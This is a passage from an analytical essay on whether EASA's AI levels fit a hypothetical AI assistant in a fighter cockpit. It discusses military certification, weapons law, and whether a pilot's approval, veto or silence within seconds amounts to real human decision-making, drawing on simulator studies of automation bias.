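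Proposed Issue 03 may make the boundary easier to apply. According to mefby, the draft describes "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only when the system gives an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors in place of a human. Both belong to Level 3. If a pilot has too many wingmen to supervise, a developer might use delegated oversight by adding a program that checks the assistant's orders and stops the bad ones. This could make the orders safer, but it would not restore the pilot's own ability to supervise them.

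Large groups of drones will make it harder to keep the assistant within Level 2B. DLR's *Europe's Next Generation Combat Network* describes the Future Combat Air System, a European project for the 2040s, as a crewed fighter combined with many remotely piloted drones. DLR's study for the project covers certification requirements for AI and possible limits on what its functions may do. To keep such a system at 2B, a developer could limit how often the assistant changes the drones' tasks, or let it direct only a few drones independently at a time. If neither is acceptable, the developer would have to treat the system as Level 3, for which Issue 02 contains no guidance.

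## The case against using EASA's levels for combat functions

EASA wrote its levels for civil flights, where crews do not face enemy fire or decide whether to attack. The case against using them in combat is that they measure only how a person and a system divide the work, and leave out much of what makes a combat decision serious. No authority or researcher is known to have rejected the levels outright for this reason, but several have described gaps that support the argument.

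The clearest problem is target recognition, which ranks at the bottom for both AI level and criticality even though a wrong identification could lead to an attack on civilians. For example, software on a surveillance drone labels an object in an image as a truck or a missile launcher, and a person decides what to do about it. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, puts such a system at Level 1A because it only supports analysis. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) assigns a similar function to assurance level E, the lowest, because a failure would not endanger the flight. By contrast, the thesis places the automatic release of flares, which divert incoming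 missiles, at 3B, the top of the AI scale.

The counterargument is that an air force would do better to adapt EASA's material than to start afresh. Capdevila Llompart finds the civil guidance "necessary but not sufficient" and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement to fill the gaps. She expects shared rules to save time and money for aircraft that need both civil and military approval. The history of software standards supports her. Armed forces long wrote their own because they believed their needs were unique, but many military programmes now require DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software.

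That precedent supports borrowing EASA's methods more than its levels. DO-178C covers how carefully a developer must build and test software, which is much the same problem in any aircraft. The AI levels, however, describe a relationship between a person and a machine, which combat may change.

### Who decides for military aircraft

EU aviation and AI law do not cover a fighter's assistant. Article 2(3)(a) of the Basic Regulation excludes aircraft carrying out military, customs, police and similar activities under the control of a member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, also excludes state aircraft.

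The first of the two EU exclusions depends on what the aircraft is doing, and the second on whether the system has any other purpose. An aircraft with both civil and military uses can therefore still be subject to EASA review. The A400M transport, for example, has an EASA type certificate for civil operation as well as a military certification. In Capdevila Llompart's example, the developer of a learned missile-avoidance system for the A400M would have to show EASA that the system will not release flares or start evasive manoeuvres in civil airspace, perhaps by disabling it there. She notes that fighters have only ever received military certification, so this question would not arise for the hypothetical assistant.

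The decision falls instead to national military authorities, such as the Luftfahrtamt der Bundeswehr in Germany and the Military Aviation Authority in the United Kingdom. The European Defence Agency runs a forum that writes common airworthiness requirements, but each country chooses whether to adopt them. According to Capdevila Llompart, the forum had not begun work on machine learning by late 2023. De Cacqueray and colleagues report that a working group led by the agency has since published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence, meant as a basis for future standards.

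Military approval also includes qualification, which has no civil equivalent. Certification shows that an aircraft is safe to fly, while qualification shows that it does what the customer's contract specifies, such as surviving a given share of missile attacks. Qualification covers much of what EASA's levels leave out.

### Approval without an AI level

One military system with a neural network has already gone through certification without an AI level. The A400M's missile warner uses a network trained by supervised learning to recognise missiles in infrared images. Capdevila Llompart reports that its certification followed the ordinary rules for large aeroplanes and that the software assessment used DO-178 with no special treatment of the learned part. The warner was then trained further on the missile types named in the contract and tested against the contract's performance requirements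 in a separate demonstration. This system evidently did not need an AI level, but it only detects missiles and does not share decisions with the crew.

The UK's guidance does not use the levels either. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, issued on 10 October 2025 as Regulatory Notice 2025/04, covers AI in safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It lists EASA's AI Roadmap as guidance "for consideration", citing Issue 02 in a footnote, alongside three other sources, including a University of York method for building a safety case around machine learning. The notice does not mention AI levels or discuss weapons.

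Under the notice, the applicant raises a Military Certification Review Item, the military counterpart of EASA's Certification Review Item, and seeks the authority's agreement on how to assure the AI. The authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, and that conventional safety monitors limit what the whole system can do. An applicant could include an AI level in its proposal, but the notice does not require one.

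The notice contains a different way to judge AI that replaces or complements an existing approach, including human decision-making. The applicant must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system performs at least as well overall. For the hypothetical assistant, this might mean comparing how many wingmen are lost when pilots assign the tasks and when the assistant does. The comparison would measure the assistant's performance but not whether the pilot can still stop it, so it could complement an AI level but not replace one.

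The Military Aviation Authority has widened the range of AI systems it covers. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) covered systems with a "direct influence" on the flight path, but the 2025 notice drops the word "direct". A route planner that feeds the autopilot would probably be in scope under both documents. There is now a stronger case for including a threat list that leads the pilot to turn.

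### What researchers do with the levels

Of the military studies, only Capdevila Llompart's thesis is known to have applied the levels to particular functions. It uses EASA's February 2023 draft, so some of its results differ from those a reading of Issue 02 would give.

| Function | Level in the thesis | Reading under Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising military objects from a drone | 1A | 1A |
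| Warning of a missile | 1A | 1A |
| Suggesting corrections to the operator of a refuelling boom | 1B | 1B |
| Flying an evasive manoeuvre after the pilot authorises it | 2B | 2A, or possibly 1B |
| Releasing flares automatically, with no override | 3B | 3B |
| Flying several drones in formation | 3A or 3B | Depends on what the operator can override |

The evasive manoeuvre has the most doubtful classification. The thesis assigns it Level 2B because the human and the system collaborate. But the system has no authority in EASA's sense if the pilot must authorise the manoeuvre before anything happens, and the thesis describes no reallocation of tasks during the flight. The thesis seems to have set the level too high by using "collaborate" in its everyday sense.

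The refuelling example shows that the scale can work for a military task. A tanker's boom operator guides a rigid pipe into the receiving aircraft. In one version, a neural network locates the receiver and the system suggests moving the boom left, right, up or down. In another, which the thesis classifies as 3A, the system moves the boom itself while the operator oversees it. The two versions share much of their technology, but the scale separates them by what is left for the operator to do. However, refuelling is among the military tasks that most resemble civil flying, and Capdevila Llompart chose it partly because it fitted the scope of EASA's draft.

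Her thesis includes a separate catalogue of military AI in eleven domains, such as autonomous flight, reconnaissance, mission planning, countermeasures and autonomous weapons. It marks each application as critical, critical only in military use, or non-critical. The introduction to the catalogue mentions autonomy levels, but the table contains none. The table rates dynamic route planning, threat detection and weapon selection as non-critical. These ratings make sense only if "critical" refers to the safety of the aircraft. An air force that used them to decide how carefully to check an assistant could badly underestimate the harm the assistant might do.

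The 2025 paper by de Cacqueray and colleagues at Airbus Defence and Space mentions Levels 1 and 2 when describing EASA's work but assigns neither to its two use cases, aerial refuelling and target recognition. It tests whether the civil process for developing and verifying a learned model also suits military products, and concludes that the process is highly relevant. The paper excludes human factors, security and ethics.

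*Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* (Monzon Diaz, 2023), an earlier conference paper from the same company, describes the levels without applying them. It uses the older division into Levels 1, 2 and 3, with only Level 3 split in two, and its examples are civil, such as automatic taxiing and predicting when parts will need maintenance.

These three German works are not independent of one another. Monzon Diaz co-supervised the thesis, and Capdevila Llompart later co-wrote the 2025 paper. Airbus also builds aircraft that need both civil and military approval, so it has a commercial interest in shared rules.

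In *Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation*, Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Madrid propose a method for writing a new military standard from existing ones. They start with a draft that combines military airworthiness requirements, civil software standards, and EASA's Roadmap and Concept Paper. They then compare further documents with the draft, one at a time, and record what each one adds or contradicts. When they tried this with a general report on trustworthy AI, they found that the draft did not cover misuse through over-reliance. Issue 02 does address over-reliance, so a later draft might already close this gap. The intended application is air combat, but they do not discuss the AI levels or indicate whether the new standard would keep them.

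Other work has started from military aviation. Costello reports on a summit where specialists from government, industry and academia agreed on a framework for certifying autonomous functions, using the example of an uncrewed aircraft that refuels in flight. In India, *Certification of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* sets out separate roadmaps for civil aviation and the air force, followed by a policy to align the two.

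Military users can evidently adopt EASA's assurance methods without its levels, but this has been easiest where they have left out human factors. The UK notice concentrates on safety evidence, and the Airbus paper expressly excludes human factors. The best practical argument for keeping the levels is that an air force that wanted Issue 02's human-factors objectives for an assistant that directs wingmen would need either the levels or some other way to choose among those objectives.

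### Accepted risk, mission failure and the enemy

One way to test the objection is to change only the factor the scale leaves out, while keeping the division of work between pilot and assistant the same. If the level does not change, the omission shows only that the level is not enough on its own.

Military aviation accepts more risk to the aircraft than civil aviation does. Capdevila Llompart gives the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion for civil design and one in 100 million for military design. The risk table she reproduces includes a zone that is acceptable only for military operations. An air force might let the route planner choose a lower route behind a ridge than a civil authority would allow, but the planner's AI level would not change if the pilot could still check and reverse each route.

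EASA's scale already covers an assistant that also chooses how much risk to accept, because its level could rise as it gains more freedom to decide. For example, the pilot might set a limit before take-off, such as a 2 per cent chance of being hit. If the assistant raised this to 5 per cent during the flight because it judged the target important, the pilot could hardly check that decision.

Mission failure does not affect the AI level either. A route that brings the fighter to the target ten minutes late may be safe and still ruin the mission. Leaving out mission failure has more effect on the assurance work. At assurance level E, DO-178C requires nothing further once the authority has confirmed that level. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend following the civil process for target recognition, because the mission depends on that function. Mission and safety are also harder to separate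 than these studies suggest. Capdevila Llompart treats missile warning as non-critical because a failure affects the mission rather than the flight, but an undetected missile can destroy the aircraft.

Of the factors EASA's levels omit, an enemy is the most likely to change the assistant's level, because it can interfere with the pilot's ability to check the assistant. Decoys can imitate real targets, and jammers can corrupt sensor data. An enemy who had learned how the route planner behaves could switch on a radar just to push the fighter toward a hidden missile battery. Developers can train models to resist such deception. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest including decoys in 10 per cent of the images in most of their datasets, and in 40 per cent of the images in datasets that test robustness.

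Classification at Level 2A depends on the pilot's ability to cross-check the assistant's decisions, whereas a display remains at Level 1A even when it shows false information. In EASA's landing example, the pilot can look for the runway. A fighter pilot may have only the sensor data that caused the assistant's error. If the assistant merges two conflicting bearings into one false position and hides the originals, the pilot cannot notice the error, and 2A is hard to defend. The developer could avoid this by keeping the original bearings available on the display. The pilot might still be deceived, but no more than without the assistant.

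Secrecy is another problem. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that a military customer may be unable to share every detail of its operations, leaving the developer with an incomplete description of where and how the system will work. They are concerned about training data, but the same gap would affect classification. An applicant that does not know how many wingmen the air force plans to use, or how strong the jamming will be, cannot show that a pilot will be able to supervise the assistant. The air force might have to write that part of the ConOps or do the classification itself.

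### Decisions to use weapons

The law of armed conflict governs attacks whatever equipment the attacker uses. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must direct their operations only against military objectives and do everything feasible to verify their targets. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of these rules as customary law.

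The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI include lawfulness, human accountability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither the directive nor the principles use EASA's scale.

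Suppose an air force built a version of the hypothetical assistant that could fire weapons from armed wingmen. The assistant might label a vehicle as a missile launcher (1A), recommend attacking it (1B), fire after the pilot approves (2A), or choose the target and fire unless the pilot intervenes (2B at least). If the vehicle is actually a bus, attacking it does the same harm in all four cases. The duty to verify the target also applies in all four, although the pilot has less opportunity to do so when the assistant fires without waiting for approval.

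The presence of a weapon therefore does not change the level. An assistant that acts on the pilot's decision can be at 2A whether it lowers the landing gear or fires a missile. Policy can change which levels an air force permits. If a country requires a person to approve every attack, its developers cannot build the weapon function at 2B, even if they could meet all of EASA's objectives for that level.

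The assistant can influence the decision to fire even when weapon release is kept out of the allocation scheme. A pilot with a few seconds to act may shoot at a contact because the threat list shows it as hostile. Jamming raises fewer legal questions of this kind, since the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and jamming a military radar would not normally count as one. The hypothetical assistant's legal risk lies mainly in the threat list, which has the lowest AI level of its three functions.

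The new military levels that Capdevila Llompart suggests a NATO agreement could introduce would not solve this problem, because one scale cannot rank both how much a system decides and how much harm a decision can do. Her proposal to divide military avionics into general, mission and weapon systems, each with its own certification criteria, is more promising. If an authority recorded that category beside the AI level, it could require stronger evidence for target recognition at 1A, when the result will guide a weapon, than for landing gear at 2A.

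## When approval, veto or silence counts as the pilot's decision

Many cockpit assistants could have a switch that the pilot presses to accept a proposal, which the aircraft then carries out. Whether such an assistant is at Level 1B or 2A depends on what EASA counts as the pilot's decision and whether it matters who performs the resulting action, and Issue 02 gives more than one answer.

### One design at two levels

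The radio and landing-configuration examples have already shown that EASA is inconsistent about automatic action after a human decision. Three passages conflict:

- In its overview, EASA has the end user implement all actions at Level 1, and calls the way decisions are implemented "the key distinction" from Level 2.
- In a note to the boundary rules, it allows automatic action at Level 1 but calls this "not relevant to the AI Level classification".
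- In the rule on 1B and 2A, it places automatic action at 2A "even when the decision is taken by the end user".

Suppose the assistant proposes one defensive turn, the pilot presses accept and the aircraft turns. The overview rules out Level 1 because the pilot has not implemented the action. Under the note, the automatic turn does not count and the pilot made the decision, so the assistant is at 1B. The third passage puts it at 2A. For the same software, display and switch, the developer would face ten human-factors objectives at 1B and up to 24 at 2A.

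The number of steps in an action can't be what separates the levels, because EASA also describes Level 1B as support for choosing "a course of actions". The passages therefore can't be reconciled by pointing out that tuning a radio takes one step while configuring an aircraft for landing takes several.

A better reading depends on what the approval leaves the assistant to decide. Once a pilot accepts a radio frequency, the assistant has nothing left to choose. A pilot who decides to land, however, has not chosen when to extend the flaps or lower the landing gear, so the assistant has to work out the timing. On this reading, an accept switch fits 1B if the pilot has approved every aspect of the action that matters, and 2A if the assistant still has choices to make. This fits EASA's statement that Level 1 implies "no capability of decision-making" for the system. It also accounts for both of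 EASA's examples, although airline crews configure an aircraft by a fixed procedure, so the assistant may not choose very much in the landing example.

EASA does not state this criterion, and an applicant could not be sure an authority would accept it. The rule on doubtful cases then favours 2A, unless the design closely resembles the radio example.

### What the 2026 draft changes

There is no public sign that Proposed Issue 03 resolves the conflict. According to mefby, the draft separates Levels 1 and 2 by who makes the decision. At Level 1 "the human still makes every call", and at Level 2 the AI can "automatically select and carry out actions". A literal reading would favour 1B for the accept switch, because the assistant carries out the turn but the pilot selects it.

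However, that essay covers only the draft's opening chapters. In Issue 02, the troublesome passages are in both the introduction and the later classification rules. EASA's announcement of the draft describes the new techniques and Level 3 but mentions no change to the boundary between 1B and 2A.

EASA's September 2026 conference paper suggests the opposite answer. Its phrase "automatic decisions or actions" could mean that an automatic action is enough for Level 2 even when a person has made the decision. The phrase comes from a one-line summary for aviation directors, not a classification rule, but it shows that the ambiguity remained three months after the draft's publication.

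### Five ways to start a manoeuvre

The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens includes a ten-point scale for decisions and actions. At point five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At point six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, and at point seven it acts and then informs the human. EASA adopted the paper's four functions but not this scale, so its table has no separate rows for approval, veto and reporting afterwards.

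The table below applies Issue 02 to five designs for a defensive manoeuvre, assuming the pilot has time to judge the assistant's proposal. The levels are an interpretation of EASA's text.

| Design | If the pilot does nothing | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand | No manoeuvre | 1B |
| Pilot presses accept | No manoeuvre | 1B if approval settles the whole manoeuvre, otherwise 2A |
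| Pilot approves a class of manoeuvres before the mission | The assistant manoeuvres | 2A if the class is narrow, otherwise 2B |
| Assistant acts unless the pilot vetoes | The assistant manoeuvres | 2A |
| Assistant acts and reports | The assistant manoeuvres | 2A or 2B if the pilot can still stop it, otherwise Level 3 |

When the pilot flies by hand, the assistant only gives advice. It may do so without being asked, as EASA's radio application does when it detects a new frequency in the audio. Giving unrequested advice therefore does not raise the AI level.

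With an accept switch, the level depends on how specific the approved action is. If the pilot approves a turn to a given heading at a given rate, the approval covers nearly everything. If the pilot approves "evade" and a learned model adjusts the turn as the missile approaches, the assistant is still making choices after the approval. Reversing the turn halfway through would be a new decision and, in a strict consent mode, would need a new approval.

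Approving actions before the mission lets the pilot think without the pressure of an incoming missile. For example, the pilot might authorise defensive turns above 1,500 metres against any missile that two sensors have confirmed. But the value of the approval depends on how well the pilot understands what it covers, and it may be hours old when the assistant acts on it. If the limits are factory settings, or the squadron's planners chose them and the pilot only loaded the file, it is hard to call the result the pilot's decision. The pilot should also be able to withdraw the approval in flight.

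A veto gives the pilot the same information and time as an accept switch, but silence lets the proposal go ahead instead of stopping it. A pilot may stay silent because the proposal looks right, or because they are looking at a wingman and have not seen it. The pilot has made a decision only in the first case, but the assistant receives the same input in both.

EASA seems to accept veto mode at Level 2A, because its automatic landing example works this way. As in that example, the classification must depend on whether the pilot can check the decision in time.

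An assistant that acts and reports can still be at Level 2 if it reports when the manoeuvre begins and the pilot can break off the manoeuvre. EASA requires the end user at Level 2 to be able to override the system's actions "at any time", and a pilot who receives the report only after the manoeuvre has ended can no longer override it.

Some fighters already have automation that starts a manoeuvre by itself. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the US Air Force's F-16s predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot can override it. The system uses conventional software, so it would have no AI level, and its decision is much simpler than a choice among evasive manoeuvres. It waits until almost the last moment to avoid interfering with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, but a missile defence that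 waited as long might not have enough time to work.

### A twelve-second example

The following numbers are invented. A warning receiver detects a missile 12 seconds before it would reach the fighter. The assistant needs 3 seconds to identify the missile and work out a defence, which is a hard left turn with a descent. The manoeuvre takes 5 seconds to have its effect. The time left to judge the advice is

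12 − 3 − 5 = 4 seconds.

The manoeuvre must begin no later than seven seconds after the warning. If the pilot needs one second to notice and read the advice and half a second to move a hand, only 2.5 seconds remain to think about it. In that time, the pilot might check that the missile is coming from the right and that there is no hill to the left, but probably could not compare two alternative manoeuvres.

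After pressing the accept switch, the pilot benefits from not having to fly the manoeuvre precisely and can look at something else. The switch does not give the pilot more time to think than flying by hand, because pressing it takes about as long as moving the stick.

In veto mode, the assistant could display its proposal at three seconds and act at seven. The pilot would have the same four seconds, but the aircraft would lose any advantage from turning earlier. A developer might therefore shorten the countdown to one second. By the figures above, the pilot would then have only just read the proposal when the aircraft turned, with no time left to decide whether to veto it.

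With approval before the mission, the assistant can begin at three seconds and have a margin of four seconds. The same is true if it acts and reports, except that nobody has approved the manoeuvre in advance. In both designs, the pilot can break off the manoeuvre during its five seconds, but breaking off halfway may be worse than either completing the turn or never starting it.

Small changes in timing have large effects on these results. If jamming delays the advice by two seconds, the pilot has two seconds to judge it instead of four. If the missile is detected 20 seconds out, the pilot has 12 seconds. The same assistant could therefore offer advice when a missile is distant but give something close to an order when it is near. Because the AI level is static, the applicant would have to justify it for the shortest warning time at which the assistant is meant to be used under the ConOps.

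Over many warnings, veto mode can produce more correct manoeuvres than consent mode. Suppose the assistant's advice is right in 95 of 100 cases, and the pilot responds within the four seconds in 80. In consent mode, the other 20 cases end with no manoeuvre. In veto mode, the assistant manoeuvres in all 20, and it is right in about 19 of them if its errors are unrelated to the pilot's attention. An air force would have good reason to want those 19 manoeuvres, but a ConOps would be wrong to describe them as the pilot's decisions, because the assistant made them.

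### Experiments on advice and consent

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested how pilots use advice that may be wrong. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The experiment also varied whether the aid was accurate.

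Both displays helped when they were right, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

In EASA's terms, the status display is roughly Level 1A and the command display 1B, and the pilots acted on the advice themselves in both cases. Flying by hand therefore did not guarantee that they had judged the advice independently. For the missile example, the results support showing the missile's direction and time to impact beside the recommended turn. A status display alone might not be enough, because a pilot with four seconds, rather than the minutes an approach lasts, may not have time to work out a manoeuvre from a description.

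The classic comparison of consent and veto is Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2002), in which twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. They worked manually, with automation that needed their consent, and with automation that acted unless they objected. The decision aid was always correct for some participants and correct 95 per cent of the time for the others.

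Performance was clearly better with consent than with manual control or veto. This supports a design in which the pilot approves each order to a wingman. The support is limited because there were only twelve participants, and they did not have to fly an aircraft or evade a missile at the same time.

In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter put professional pilots in a simulator and varied the time pressure, the display and the kind of conflict hidden in the automation's proposals. The pilots had difficulty detecting the conflicts before they consented. Requiring approval therefore stopped the automation from acting alone, but did not ensure that the pilots understood what they had approved.

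In two experiments, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 558 people brief images from a simulated drone and asked them to tell enemies from civilians or allies. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. The participants were ordinary volunteers, and trained pilots might rely more on their own judgement.

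However, trained people do not always follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe. The experts had formed their own estimate before they saw the advice. A pilot who sees the recommended turn before forming a view has less to compare it with, so the rate could be higher in a cockpit.

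Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, reviewed research on which parts of a task to automate. They report that automating information gathering, analysis or action generally brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating decisions. People left out of a decision may lack the awareness to correct it, which researchers call an "out-of-the-loop error". These findings partly support EASA's note that automatic action is not relevant at Level 1. If the pilot has really made the decision, letting the aircraft carry it out is less risky than automating the decision itself.

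None of these experiments reproduces the missile example, and no known public experiment has tested fighter pilots who had a few seconds to accept or veto a learned assistant's advice. The closest evidence from a cockpit with AI is the rerouting study by Hentati and colleagues, in which six airline pilots decided fastest when they had only one route to consider. Together, the studies make it unsafe to assume that a pilot who approves advice has judged it, but they don't show how often combat pilots would accept bad advice.

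### Formal power or real use

The simplest rule would be to classify the assistant by the pilot's formal power. If nothing happens until the pilot presses accept, the pilot decides. This rule is easy to check from the design. It also fits EASA's definition of authority, since an assistant that always needs approval has no authority, however quickly the pilot approves.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) applies much the same reasoning to a tool that uses a language model to suggest possible hazards to safety analysts. The developers place it at Level 1A because an expert reviews and accepts every output before it enters any document relevant to certification, and they stress that no decision is delegated to the model. This argument is persuasive for analysts who can spend an afternoon on a scenario, but it would be much weaker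 for a pilot who has 2.5 seconds to decide.

Pilots' acceptance rates are a poor basis for classifying the assistant. If pilots accept 99 per cent of its proposals, the assistant is arguably making the decisions, but the pilots may also have checked the advice and found it good. A level based on acceptance rates would also vary between squadrons and might rise as pilots grew used to the assistant, which conflicts with EASA's rule that the level is static.

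The best criterion, which lies between these two, is whether the pilot can use the power to refuse in the time and conditions that the ConOps describes. A pilot who accepts a proposal on trust has still decided, but only if they could have judged it. The same test separates directed from supervised control. Pilots' actual behaviour is evidence of what they can do, but it does not set the level by itself.

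EASA's September 2026 conference paper links the qualification of AI tools used by aviation organisations to how people rely on their output. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a degree that matches the risk. A similar approach in the cockpit would give little credit for pressing accept after a glance, because that is not independent verification.

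The EU's AI Act does not apply to military aircraft, but the guidance on its high-risk category offers a loose parallel. According to *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), human involvement does not in itself take a system out of that category, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. EASA's levels depend instead on the human role, but in both schemes a developer has an incentive to add a person to the process to obtain a lower class.

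*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) draws a distinction that EASA's table lacks, between a person accepting or rejecting something an AI produced and a person making their own judgement with AI material as advice. In both cases, an identified person must record the reasons. The framework concerns engineering work and claims no equivalence with EASA's levels, but the distinction applies well to the cockpit. A pilot who presses the accept switch is accepting the AI's output, while a pilot who plans a turn with the help of a threat display is making their own judgement. EASA allows both at Level 1B. A pilot cannot record reasons in four seconds, so the evidence that approvals are meaningful has to come from trials before the assistant enters service.

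### How to settle a disputed case

The simulator test suggested for route changes, which mixes good and bad advice, could also settle these cases if it used the shortest warning in the ConOps. If pilots accepted 95 per cent of the good advice and 90 per cent of the bad (again, invented figures), their approval would hardly depend on the quality of the advice and so would add little to the assistant's choice. If they accepted the same share of the good advice but only 15 per cent of the bad, they would clearly be judging the advice.

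The trial also needs warnings in which the assistant gives no advice. If pilots alone choose a suitable manoeuvre in 70 per cent of cases but reject bad advice in only 10 per cent, the advice has replaced a judgement they could have made themselves. If they do badly both with and without advice, the time is too short for anyone to decide, and a better display may not help.

The other designs need different measures. For veto mode, the researchers could pause the simulation when a pilot stays silent and ask the pilot what the assistant was about to do. A pilot who answers correctly and knew how to stop it has plausibly consented. For approval before the mission, they could show pilots the rule and ask them to predict what the assistant would do in a series of situations. Pilots who often predict wrongly have approved something they do not understand. If the assistant acts first and then reports,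 the researchers could test whether pilots can break off a bad manoeuvre in time.

Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many pilots. Bad advice has to be rare, since pilots who expect it will look for it. If 5 per cent of the advice is bad and each pilot faces 20 warnings, a trial with 60 pilots produces only 60 cases of bad advice. EASA also sets no pass mark, and the authority should set one before the trial so that the applicant cannot choose it to suit the results.

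If pilots pass, an assistant with an accept switch is at Level 1B or 2A, depending on what their approval leaves undecided. If they fail, the authority should classify the assistant as if it had no switch. It would then be choosing and starting manoeuvres that the pilot cannot cross-check, which rules out both levels. Counting the switch anyway would let a developer obtain a low level by adding one that pilots have no time to use. An applicant could still object, with some force, that EASA's definition of authority mentions only the need for approval, not how well the pilot gives it.

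The hand-flown version would stay at 1B even if pilots failed, because the assistant doesn't carry out any actions. Its developer would instead have a problem with EXP-12, which requires explanations that help the pilot judge whether an action is appropriate.

A higher level would not improve the failed design. At 2B, the assistant would have to be able to argue for its proposals, and Irons and colleagues point out that collaboration adds time-consuming exchanges. The developer would do better to give the pilot more time or reduce what the pilot has to judge. Cutting the assistant's computation from three seconds to one would extend the four-second window to six. Alternatively, the pilot could approve a narrow class of turns before take-off, and the trial could then test whether the pilot understood what they had approved.

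## What separates cooperation from collaboration

If pilots have no time to use an assistant's accept switch, the assistant does not qualify as Level 2A, but this does not make it a collaborator. Systems at both Level 2A and Level 2B can decide and act. EASA distinguishes the levels by three capabilities of a 2B system: taking over some authority on decisions, sharing situation awareness and readjusting the allocation of tasks in real time. Its definitions of cooperation and collaboration also differ on communication and on whose goal the team pursues. EASA does not rank these five features or explain how to classify a system that has only some of them. The table gives an interpretation of Issue 02 for each feature.

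| Feature | Necessary for 2B? | Sufficient for 2B? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial authority | Yes | Nearly always |
| Shared situation awareness | By the wording, yes | No |
| Real-time reallocation of tasks | By the wording, yes | Yes, if the system can make the change without approval |
| Two-way communication | Yes in some form, but speech is only typical | No |
| Shared goal | By the wording, yes | No |

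If a 2B system strictly needs all five, a developer whose assistant redirects wingmen without approval could remove the display that informs the pilot, then argue for 2A because the assistant no longer shares situation awareness. The developer would have fewer objectives to meet even though the pilot would know less.

A more sensible reading is that authority and reallocation describe what the assistant can take from the pilot, while shared awareness and communication are what the pilot needs in return. EASA requires the latter two through its 2B objectives. On this reading, an assistant that makes decisions but keeps the pilot uninformed is a 2B system that fails its objectives, or is beyond 2B if the pilot can no longer intervene. EASA does not say this explicitly, but its table of levels supports it by listing only the system's function and the end user's authority.

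### Partial authority

Authority is the criterion with the strongest support in the text, since the end user's authority is partial only at 2B in the table of levels. A system therefore needs some authority of its own to be at 2B. Nearly all systems with some authority are at that level, but EASA's automatic taxi example is at 2A even though it reads back clearances without approval.

An assessor can use simulator recordings to check who held authority over a decision. For each type of decision, the recording should show when the assistant decided, when the display informed the pilot, and when it became too late to change the outcome. Suppose the display shows a new jamming order half a second before the wingman starts to transmit. Nobody approved the order or had time to check it, so the assistant held authority over it, even if the applicant's ConOps describes the pilot as in charge.

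### Shared situation awareness

EASA writes that cooperation "does not imply" shared situation awareness, but a 2A system may still provide it, so its presence cannot prove that a system is 2B. Its absence is harder to interpret because EASA words the requirement in two ways. Collaboration implies the "capability" to share awareness, while supervised control means "maintaining" it. An applicant whose pilots lose track of the wingmen during hard turns could more easily meet the first wording.

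It is also unclear what shared situation awareness means when one partner is a machine. Much of the research starts from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot might see a radar symbol, understand that it marks missiles that can reach a wingman and expect a launch within a minute.

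*Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews two main ways of extending situation awareness to teams. In Endsley's approach, each member knows what their own role requires, and shared awareness covers the information that several roles have in common. In the rival theory of distributed awareness, members hold different but compatible views and pass on only what a teammate can use. The paper favours compatible views for teams of people and AI.

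Requiring compatible pictures of the situation is also more workable for a fighter than requiring identical ones. The assistant tracks more contacts than the pilot can follow, and the pilot knows things that no sensor detects, such as a warning given at the briefing, so no assistant could pass a test that required identical pictures. An assessor can reasonably ask whether the pilot and the assistant each received what they needed from the other.

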